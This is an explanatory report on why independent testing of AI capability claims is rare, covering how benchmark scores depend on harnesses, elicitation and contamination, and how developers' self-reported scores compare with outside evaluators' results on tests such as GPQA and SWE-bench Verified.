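# Independent evaluation of AI capabilities: why it is rare, and in which fields it is strong

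## What an evaluation is and what makes it independent

Independent evaluation of AI capabilities is the testing of what AI systems can do by people who neither built the systems nor answer to the companies that did. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text. They can write prose and computer code, answer questions and, when connected to other software, work through tasks with many steps. A company that releases such a model usually publishes capability claims with it. These are public statements that the model can do certain kinds of task, and most include a test score. Buyers use these scores to choose products, and regulators and researchers also rely on them.

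Most of the scores come from the companies themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the firms building the most advanced models largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Such a firm can get flattering scores without cheating, because testing an AI system involves dozens of small decisions, many of them defensible either way, and whoever makes them shapes the result.

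### From a question to a percentage

In a mathematics evaluation, for example, someone writes 200 questions and an answer key. A program called the harness sends each question to the model with instructions and perhaps a worked example, then collects the answers. The harness also determines whether the model can run code, how long it may reason, what it can store between steps and whether it can try again after a failure. Next, a scoring rule turns each answer into a mark. Where a question has one right answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the key. A legal memo has no answer key, so evaluators write a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each grade, and human experts or another language model apply it. Finally, someone adds up the marks. If the model gets 160 of the 200 mathematics questions right, the company reports a score of 80%.

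A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with its scoring rule. An evaluation is the whole act of testing a particular model on a benchmark, including the harness. Usage varies, however. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, uses "evaluation" to mean the set of tasks itself. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It also separates capability tests, which measure what a system can do, from tests of what it tends to do and from attempts to break its safeguards.

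Every step in an evaluation can change the score. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly one time in three. If it gets a single attempt, its chance of earning the mark is one in three. Under pass@5, which requires only one success in five attempts, its chance is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Neither rule is wrong. A single attempt is closer to what a user ordinarily gets, while pass@5 is closer to the limit of what the model can achieve when someone is there to recognise the right answer.

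A reader can reconstruct almost none of this from a score alone. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, achieves 0.994 on a benchmark called MATH. The figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a shortened version of the benchmark, as published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The researchers also built a database of more than 100,000 reported results. For 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing.

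The 80% could mean the share of these particular questions that the model answered correctly, or the share it would be expected to answer correctly across the wider population of questions like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in its report AI 800-3. People who quote scores nearly always mean the second. If the 200 questions are a random draw from that population, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The model's real rate could then plausibly be between 74% and 86%, so a rival with a reported score of 83% is not clearly better.

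### Effort and leaked questions

A score also depends on how hard the tester tries. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so testers who want to know what a model can do adjust prompts, tools and reasoning time until it performs near its best. This work is called elicitation. Testers who put in too little effort miss abilities that the model has, while those who tune on the questions used for the reported score end up fitting the set-up to the quirks of the test. The International Network's guide ranks this second mistake among the most common and consequential in elicitation. It advises testers to divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over, for the reported score.

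Evaluators face an unavoidable trade-off in choosing prompts. Using identical prompts for every model makes scores easier to compare but may understate what some models can do. Tailoring prompts to each model gets closer to its best performance, but part of the difference between two models' scores then comes from the skill and patience of the people who tailored the prompts. A developer knows its own model best, so its harness and an outsider's can produce different scores for the same model on the same questions.

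Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Companies gather training text largely from the web, where published test questions also appear. A model that was trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out, and nobody can tell from the score which happened. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions the testers keep from developers.

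NIST (2026) set out a clear example in July, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment on data that it does not release. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in video. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it tests every model on the same data, scores them all the same way, and posts the results on a public website. NIST also cautions, as commercial announcements tend not to, that with so few tasks, nobody should expect a model's performance on them to carry over to new ones.

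Outsiders are better placed than developers to keep a test secret. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) makes this a main argument for independent testing, since a developer that has the questions will be tempted to tailor its work to them, and a test stops measuring what it used to measure once people aim for it. But if a model runs only on its developer's computers, an outsider has to send the questions there and rely on the developer's assurance that nobody keeps them. Readers also cannot check secret questions for mistakes, so the same paper calls for independent testers to show that they have checked the validity of their tests.

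### Three kinds of party

Auditors classify audits by the relationship between the auditor and the organization being audited, and AI researchers have borrowed the scheme. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In a second-party evaluation, an outside body runs the test, but the developer hires that body or sets its terms. In a third-party evaluation, the developer does not own, hire or direct the body that runs the test. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, defines third parties similarly, as bodies that have no contract with the developer.

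Everyday use of "third party" is looser, which matters when a company announces that third parties have checked its model. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people would apply the term to a consultant the company hires, although the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes third-party assessments as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate" to confirm their claims. The stricter scheme would call an assessment second-party if the firm picks the assessor and sets the terms.

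People in the field know that its vocabulary is unsettled. Experts at a workshop of Stanford, MIT and Princeton asked for better terminology, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. In January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. In August, NIST was still inviting comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" mean, as part of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

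*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places the three kinds of party on one spectrum of independence. It notes that the most independent people far outnumber any company's employees, bring expertise the company lacks, have no conflict of interest, and can respond quickly when a problem appears. A spectrum describes independence better than three separate categories because an outside tester can be free of the developer in one respect and bound to it in another.

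### Five questions about control

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and continue testing over time. Most of these conditions depend on who writes the test, who runs it, who pays for it, who controls access to the system, and who decides what to publish.

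Whoever writes a mathematics test decides what counts as mathematics, so a developer that writes its own can favour topics its model handles well. Whoever runs the test chooses the harness, the amount of elicitation and the number of attempts. Different institutions can hold these two powers. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model. They also rated twelve African evaluation projects and found that control over design without control over computing, funding and model access never yielded more than partial independence. The sample is small and the ratings are the researchers' own, but the finding is plausible because a group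 that cannot run its own test cannot rerun it to check an odd result.

Payment influences evaluators less openly. Kalkar and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever the developer commissions the test. A testing firm that hopes for next year's contract can work out, without being told, which findings would please the client. Adan and colleagues extend the worry to researchers who depend on a company's free computing credits, which the company can withdraw.

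Evaluators can easily get access to a product on sale, but access to anything else is difficult. Before release, only people the developer invites can test a model, and the developer decides which version they see, for how long and with which safeguards on. The same holds for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges good reasons for agreements that set such terms, including security, but warns that excessive control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the independence of their work.

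Control over publication can distort the record even when every test is honest. Suppose a model would, in the long run, answer 80% of questions of a certain kind correctly, and its maker commissions five separate tests of 200 new questions each. Each result has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the highest of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard errors, or 3.2 points, above the true rate. If the company publishes only its best result, the published figure will average about 83%, and that average rises with the number of tests it commissions.

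### The same 80% under five arrangements

The same score can come from very different evaluations. For example, a hypothetical model's score of 80% on a mathematics test could reach the public in any of five ways.

| Arrangement | Writes the test | Runs it | Pays | Controls access | Decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a university's public test | Outsider | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
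| A hired firm runs the university's public test | Outsider | Outsider | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| An institute runs private questions under an agreement | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Developer | Developer |
| The developer enters a government's blind test | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Developer | Outsider |
| A research group runs secret questions unasked | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |

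When the developer runs the university's test, outsiders are the answer to only one of the five questions, who wrote the test. The score is a first-party result, though the announcement will probably mention the university and readers may take the score for the university's finding. The developer chose the harness and could have withheld a score of 60%, and the model may have trained on the questions, which have been public for years.

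When a developer hires a firm to run the test, the one improvement is that someone with no model to sell handles the harness. The firm may notice, for instance, that the developer's usual set-up gives its own model more attempts than rival models get. But the model is as likely as before to have trained on the test questions, and the developer can still choose not to publish a bad result.

The institute in the table tests the model before release. It brings private test questions and its own budget, so the answer to three of the five questions is an outsider, and the 80% is much less likely to reflect memorized answers. But if the agreement gives the developer final say over the report, the evaluation is second-party even though no money changed hands, because the institute works on the developer's terms. A reader can believe the 80% and still not know how many other numbers the institute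 produced.

In a government's blind test, the developer decides only whether to enter. This is third-party evaluation, and an 80% score from it is about as reliable as a score gets. But opt-in tests tend to attract developers who expect to do well, and some also let developers withhold their results afterwards. The resulting table may be accurate on every line and still make the field look better than it is.

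Only the research group that tests a model without being asked answers all five questions, and even its control over access has limits. Nobody can take away a model that anyone can download, but if the group uses an ordinary paid account, the developer can close it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The group may also get worse performance from the model than the developer would. With a better harness, the developer's engineers might have reached 88% on the same questions without cheating. Independence removes errors that come from having a stake in the answer, but it doesn't remove those that come from unfamiliarity with the system, and it may add some.

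The number of outsiders in a row is therefore only a rough guide to independence. A developer's veto over publication can undo the independence shown in the columns to its left. A developer that pays for a test may do little harm if it has given up all control over the questions and the report.

### What a strong assessment requires

A field is not well tested just because it has one good test. For comparisons between fields, from face recognition to law, an assessment counts as strong if it meets six conditions.

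1. Outsiders write the test and run it. If they only write it, the developer still picks the harness and the number of attempts. If they only run it, the developer can choose a test that suits its model.

2. The questions are held out. Otherwise a high score may be a feat of memory, and developers can train towards the test even without copying its answers.

3. The test covers the leading systems whether or not their makers agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that participation in outside assessment is voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. NIST's blind tests, for all their care, depend on volunteers as well. A buyer who wants to compare the products on the market needs the reluctant ones in the table.

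4. Testers publish unfavourable results. Kalkar and colleagues ask that evaluators issue their findings "whether favorable or unfavorable". Failures are often the more useful half of the record, since they show where a system should not be trusted with the work.

5. Testers repeat the test as systems change. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model needs fresh review once the developer deploys an update, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies frequently update systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. The questions need renewing too. Once every leading model scores near the top, the test no longer separates them.

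6. There is a human baseline or a link to real work. Without one, 80% might be a schoolchild's mark or a professor's. The International Network wants baselines to be statistically sound in their own right, which rules out a handful of volunteers with twenty minutes to spare. The link to work matters because test conditions are tidier than offices. The network's guide asks evaluators to bring a test as close as is practical to the conditions in which people will use the model.

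The list has no separate condition about who pays for the evaluation. A payer does damage mainly by influencing which questions testers ask and which results they release, and the list already covers both. This is a judgement call, and someone who thinks money also influences testers in ways that don't show up in the published record would add a seventh condition.

A more serious objection to requiring tests to go ahead without developers' consent is that evaluators may see less than they would if they signed an agreement. Evaluators can study unreleased models and their internal workings only with the developer's consent. The objection is much weaker for products already on sale, because outsiders can test what customers use, and most of the capability claims that buyers rely on concern these products.

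## How many capability claims outsiders check

Outside checks on AI can look rare or routine, depending on whether one counts the scores that developers announce, the benchmarks that produce those scores, or the models. The grid below shows how much the answers can differ, using an invented market with four models and five benchmarks. In the grid, "developer" means that only the model's developer has published a score, "outsider" means that only an outsider has, and "both" means that both have.

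| | Maths | Coding | Science | Law | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Both | Developer | Outsider | Developer | Developer |
| Model B | Both | Developer | Outsider | None | Developer |
| Model C | Outsider | Developer | Outsider | Developer | None |
| Model D | None | Developer | None | None | None |

Outsiders have repeated two of the ten scores the developers have announced, the maths scores of Models A and B, so by that count they check 20% of claims. They run two of the five benchmarks (40%) and have tested three of the four models at least once (75%).

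The grid has 14 filled cells, and eight of them (57%) contain only the developer's score. If a university ran the maths test on 50 older models whose makers never announced any scores, the filled cells would rise to 64, the developer-only share would fall to 12.5%, and outsiders would have tested 53 of 54 models. But they would still have repeated only two of the ten announced scores. Real databases contain a lot of testing like this.

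Readers of a launch announcement mostly want to know whether anyone else got the same result. The number of claims that outsiders have reproduced is the hardest to count, because it requires collecting the announcements and the outside results, then establishing that both refer to the same model and test.

### What developers announce

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the main announcement of each of the 139 model releases that 11 leading model builders made in 2025, and recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned. The builders ranged from companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba to the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Of the 139 announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks.

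Developers rarely chose the same benchmarks. Of the benchmarks used, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular was AIME 2025, which takes its questions from a mathematics competition for American school pupils and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

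These figures describe developers' choices and don't show how many of the 231 benchmarks outsiders ran, but they do suggest why outsiders would skip many of them. Setting up a benchmark takes work. A group that sets up AIME 2025 can check dozens of announced scores with it, while the same work on one of the 89 benchmarks that appeared in a single release checks only that release's claims. Lack of access is a weaker explanation here, because 104 of the 139 releases were models that anyone could download and test without permission.

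Reproducing a benchmark score may not verify the capability claim based on it. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have offered it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI first called it a coding test but later listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An outsider who gets the same LiveCodeBench score has confirmed how well the model writes programs, but not whether it reasons well in general.

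Baack and colleagues covered only one year and left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Developers also run internal tests that they never announce. The full set of developers' scores is therefore larger than the dataset and probably even more scattered.

### What release reports include

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often publish technical reports about them. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 such reports from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used code library. Eight of the 40 included an evaluation by a third party.

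Türkoğlu also found that in 22 of these reports, the developers had copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports. The columns in such a table may come from different test harnesses, even though the table looks like the result of a common test. The rival's score is often the rival's own claim, repeated without a second measurement.

In eight reports the developers instead ran the competing models themselves under one set-up. This gives a second, third-party measurement of each competitor's model, but the tester has a commercial reason not to work very hard to get the best performance from it. The Mistral 7B report was the only one in the sample to include both reruns of all its comparison models and an outside evaluation of its own model.

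The sample is small, and language models did the coding. Two models read every report, a third settled their disagreements, and a script confirmed that the quotations they gave as evidence were in the reports. No human has yet checked the result. On third-party evaluation, the two coders agreed about 37 of the 40 reports. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. That is decent agreement, but three disputed reports are many compared with a total of eight. The coding also doesn't separate testers the developer hired from those it didn't, so some of the eight may be second-party evaluations.

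Most of the reports are old by the standards of the field. Only 12 date from 2025 or 2026, and two of those included an outside evaluation. The sample also excludes 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper. These are the least documented models in the library, so their developers probably did not arrange more outside testing than the others.

### Scores that only the developer reports

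The database that Reuel and colleagues built for their evaluation cards combines scores from developers, leaderboards and outside testers. The researchers gather all the published reports of a score for each combination of model, benchmark and metric, and label the combination first-party-only if every report comes from the model's developer. One outside report is enough to remove the label, even if its score is far from the developer's, so the label doesn't measure whether the scores agree.

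In November 2026 the home page of Evaluation Cards, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, listed 134,652 combinations and attributed 92% of them to third parties and 8% to developers. A few combinations have scores from both, so the share scored only by developers may not be exactly 8%, but it must be close.

The low first-party-only share makes outside checking look more complete than it is, because it also counts models that only outsiders have tested. The example of the invented university and its 50 old models showed the same effect on a much smaller scale. The researchers give a full breakdown for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. In June 2026 the database held MMLU-Pro results for 401 models. Only outsiders had reported a score for 383 of them, only the developer for six, and both for 12. The first-party-only share was therefore 1.5%. But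 developers had reported just 18 scores, and outsiders had repeated 12 of those, or two-thirds.

Two-thirds is probably close to the best case, since MMLU-Pro is among the benchmarks that developers and outsiders use most. In June, only 180 of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the whole database had scores from both the developer and an outsider. If developers alone reported about 8% of the June pairs, as on the November page, that adds about 4,000 pairs. Developers would then have reported about 4,170 scores in total, of which outsiders had repeated roughly 4%.

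This estimate needs a wide margin of error because it combines a June count with a November percentage. It would be about 2% if the first-party-only share were 15%, and about 8% if that share were 4%. Other errors are harder to measure. The database includes whole leaderboards but holds a developer's blog post only if someone has contributed its scores, which probably makes the 4% estimate too high. Inconsistent benchmark names push the estimate the other way, because each missed match can split one benchmark into two and hide a repeated score. In a sample of 200 benchmark names that Reuel and colleagues checked, their software had matched 77.4% correctly.

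The first-party-only share is 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, which test AI agents, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. In a guide for developers, the Evaluation Cards team describes a category with only first-party scores as "a visible blind spot". Agentic results are also unusually hard to repeat. Reuel and colleagues found that every agentic result in the database lacked two settings an outsider would need, the test plan and the limits on the agent's work.

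The low figure for safety may reflect what developers announce more than how often outsiders check. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, potential harms or safety among the 231 in their dataset. If developers seldom advertise safety scores, they will seldom be the only source of one, even if outsiders examine few of their safety claims.

### Why matched pairs are scarce

One project tried to measure how far developers overstate their results by collecting as many matched pairs as it could, each made up of a developer's score and an outsider's score for the same model on the same benchmark. *How We Built This*, its methods page, describes a snapshot from 21 March 2026 with 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models itself, and 2,315 from LLM Stats, which gathers developers' own scores. The team added 353 scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, about half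 of them from developers. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlap between developers and outsiders to be useful.

Part of the loss comes from inconsistent names. The same model is "GPT-5 (high)" in one source and "gpt-5-high" in another, and "Google", "DeepMind" and "Alphabet" can all refer to one developer. The team used a language model to group the names and give each match a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score was below 0.85, they asked the model three more times, with increasing randomness in its answers, and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed. They then checked that the two scores came from the same model version, benchmark version and testing method. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, for example, count as different benchmarks.

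Better matching would help only to a limited extent, because scores can be compared only on benchmarks that both developers and outside evaluators use. According to the project's methods page, most of the data drops out because most benchmarks have scores from only one source. Artificial Analysis runs a short standard list on many models, in which Reuel and colleagues counted 15 benchmarks, while developers report scores on hundreds.

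The matched pairs are a favourable sample because they come from popular tests and from models prominent enough to attract outside evaluators. A benchmark that one developer wrote and used once will almost never yield a pair. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that developers had wholly or partly created and then used on their own models. The matched-pair team also excluded any pair whose gap was more than three standard deviations from the average for its benchmark. This guards against typing errors, but it could also remove the most exaggerated claims. In the remaining pairs, the two scores are usually close. Epoch AI found much the same when it compared developers' results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with its own.

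### What the counts miss

All these counts rely on published work, and a lot of testing is never published. A hospital or law firm that tries three products on its own files before buying one has run an outside test, perhaps a more useful one than any public benchmark, but has little reason to publish it. Government institutes and specialist firms also test models under agreements that can keep the results private. Of the 12 people Reuel and colleagues interviewed, seven test models or lead testing teams at startups, companies or government agencies. There must be more outside checking than has been published, though nobody can say how much more, and private results help only the people who can see them.

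Türkoğlu's count of eight out of 40 covers only evaluation before or at release, because a technical report published with a model cannot include tests that outsiders run later. Databases include some of those later tests. The evaluation-card database grew from about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in June to 134,652 in November, although some of the additions will be older results.

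Checks may also come too late to affect what developers advertise. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 release announcements came after the review.

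## How developers' scores compare with outside scores

Outsiders may have repeated only about 4% of the scores that developers announce, but perhaps that does little harm. If the repeated scores all match the developers' scores, a buyer can rely on the rest, just as an accountant who checks 50 of a company's 5,000 invoices and finds them all correct has good reason to trust the others.

### Eight developers on one science test

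The best evidence for this view is a comparison by Epoch AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch picked the best-performing model it had tested itself and looked up the developer's published score for it.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
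| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.

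For each model, Epoch estimated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the developer's score and its own, assuming its own score was correct. It first divided the gap by the standard error. For GPT-5, that gives 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time. Even for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, which have the largest gaps, the probability is 32%. Epoch concluded that developers seldom overstate their results systematically.

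The comparison is fair, but it could only have caught large exaggerations. With standard errors of two to three points, a gap had to reach roughly four to six points to be detected, so a developer who added three points to every score would usually have gone undetected. Six of the seven figures that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. That could easily be chance, or it could be a small bias in the developers' favour, but seven models are too few to tell.

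Comparing only each developer's best model also left out a much larger gap between scores on the same questions. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran that model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of three points. It believes the two sides used different settings but can't show which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both sides, and found that developers reported essentially none of the basic settings, while outside testers reported 16.6% of them.

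### A five-point average

GPQA is one of the easier tests to repeat, since it needs little more than the questions, four possible answers to each and a short prompt. The gaps are larger across a wider range of tests. The matched-pair project *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the SPAR research fellowship programme, found that developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than outsiders' (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

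A minority of large gaps pulls this average up, and many of the 194 pairs must be closer than five points. *How We Built This*, the project's methods page, gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, a model that scored 83.7% on GPQA in its developer's evaluation and 83.5% in an outside one. The page describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0.

Five points is a lot when the same project estimates that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the measure. Comparing a developer's own score with an outsider's score for a rival could therefore show a lead that doesn't exist or hide one that does. The project found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how much they overstate their scores.

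How often scores disagree depends on which results are counted. Reuel and colleagues looked at 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. In the broader set of all model and benchmark pairs with reports from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by that much. Neither figure shows whether the developer's score was higher, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance.

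Scores can vary widely by chance from one run to the next. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a single set-up on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which models use outside tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the model and part from the marking, because a second language model writes new marking criteria for every run. But chance should put the developer's score below the outsider's about as often as above it, so it can consistently favour developers only if they publish the best of several runs. With this much noise, publishing the best of five runs would add about 6.3 points on average.

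### The software around the model

The harness is a more common cause, and it matters most on agentic tests. SWE-bench Verified is a good example because many developers and outsiders have used it. It has 500 real problems from twelve open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which must pass automatic checks that the model hasn't seen.

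Vals AI, a firm that tests models, lists 88 results in its *SWE-bench Verified*, nearly all from one harness that gives the model only a command line. The table below compares eight of these with the developers' own figures. The developer figures for the two GPT models come from OpenAI, and the other six come from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which marks them as self-reported.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Vals AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
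|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4 | 68.8 | 11.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 6.0 |

The developer's score is higher in all eight rows, by a little over five points on average. This comparison is rough because the six models from the listing are the ones with its highest scores, which are more likely to be inflated. Developers and outside evaluators may also have set the models to reason for different lengths of time. Epoch tested the two GPT models as well. The blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (gu-log, 2026) gives Epoch's results as 68% and 74%. These second-hand figures would be close to those from Vals AI.

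A gap between a developer's score and an outside score doesn't mean that the developer invented its score. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's numbers for GPT-5.4 on a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, when it ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15.

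Outside scores are not always more accurate than developers' scores. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with Epoch's harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. They noticed that some models often failed to operate the tools in Epoch's harness, and that these failures counted as failed tasks. In February 2026 Epoch rebuilt the harness with new tools and token limits and retested key models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, their scores rose significantly, so Epoch's earlier setup had caused some of the shortfall.

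Outside scores can also be lower because of the company that hosts the model. Epoch ran GLM-4.6, another open-weight model, on GPQA through a range of hosts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short and others rejected requests, and Epoch counted those errors as wrong answers in this experiment. It normally resolves such errors before publishing scores, but that takes time, and these errors affect new models most, when people most want results.

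ARC Prize, a non-profit, measured an unusually large harness effect when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817 with an adapter that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7%.

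An outsider ran both tests, and both scores are accurate. The 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with other models, because they all had the same harness. A customer who builds on OpenAI's software may get something closer to the 99.9%. A reader who sees only one of the scores will probably assume it measures the ability of the model alone.

### A different model under the same name

Developers and outside evaluators sometimes test different versions of a system. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which the next-best model solved about 2%. BusinessGhana reported the following spring that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch, which built FrontierMath, tested the public version and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an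 internal version that used more computing power on each problem, and the set of problems had also changed.

In a similar case that same month, Meta advertised second place for Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but the site's operators said it should have made clearer that the model was customised. Llama 4 Maverick is also in Epoch's GPQA table, where chance could explain the gap between Meta's score and Epoch's.

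### From agreement to trust

The developers' scores that outsiders have checked come mostly from popular tests that are easy to repeat, which is where scores agree best, so they are not a representative sample. The average gap between developers' scores and outside scores is about one point on GPQA. It is about five points on SWE-bench Verified, where results depend far more on the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. Many of the scores that nobody repeats come from tests at least as complicated as SWE-bench, so agreement on GPQA is weak evidence that outsiders would get similar results on those tests.

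Some developer and outside scores that appear to agree may come from a single measurement. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had 95.0% on a leaderboard of mostly self-reported SWE-bench results, and that Vals AI had independently confirmed it at 95.00%. The same leaderboard gave Claude Opus 4.8 88.6%, and so did Vals AI. Because scores on this test vary by chance from run to run, two matches to a tenth of a percentage point make it likely that somebody copied a figure.

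Even a real match between a developer's score and an outside score doesn't rule out contamination, because both come from putting the same questions to the same model, and anything it memorized in training can affect both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks.

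OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, usually because the checks tested for something missing from the description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the answers should struggle to score much above 84%. By September 2026, 17 entries in the Vals AI table were above that level, led by Claude Opus 5 with 97%. Vals AI is an outside evaluator and used nearly the same procedure for every model, but scores this high probably still depend partly on memorized answers or skill at guessing what the checks require.

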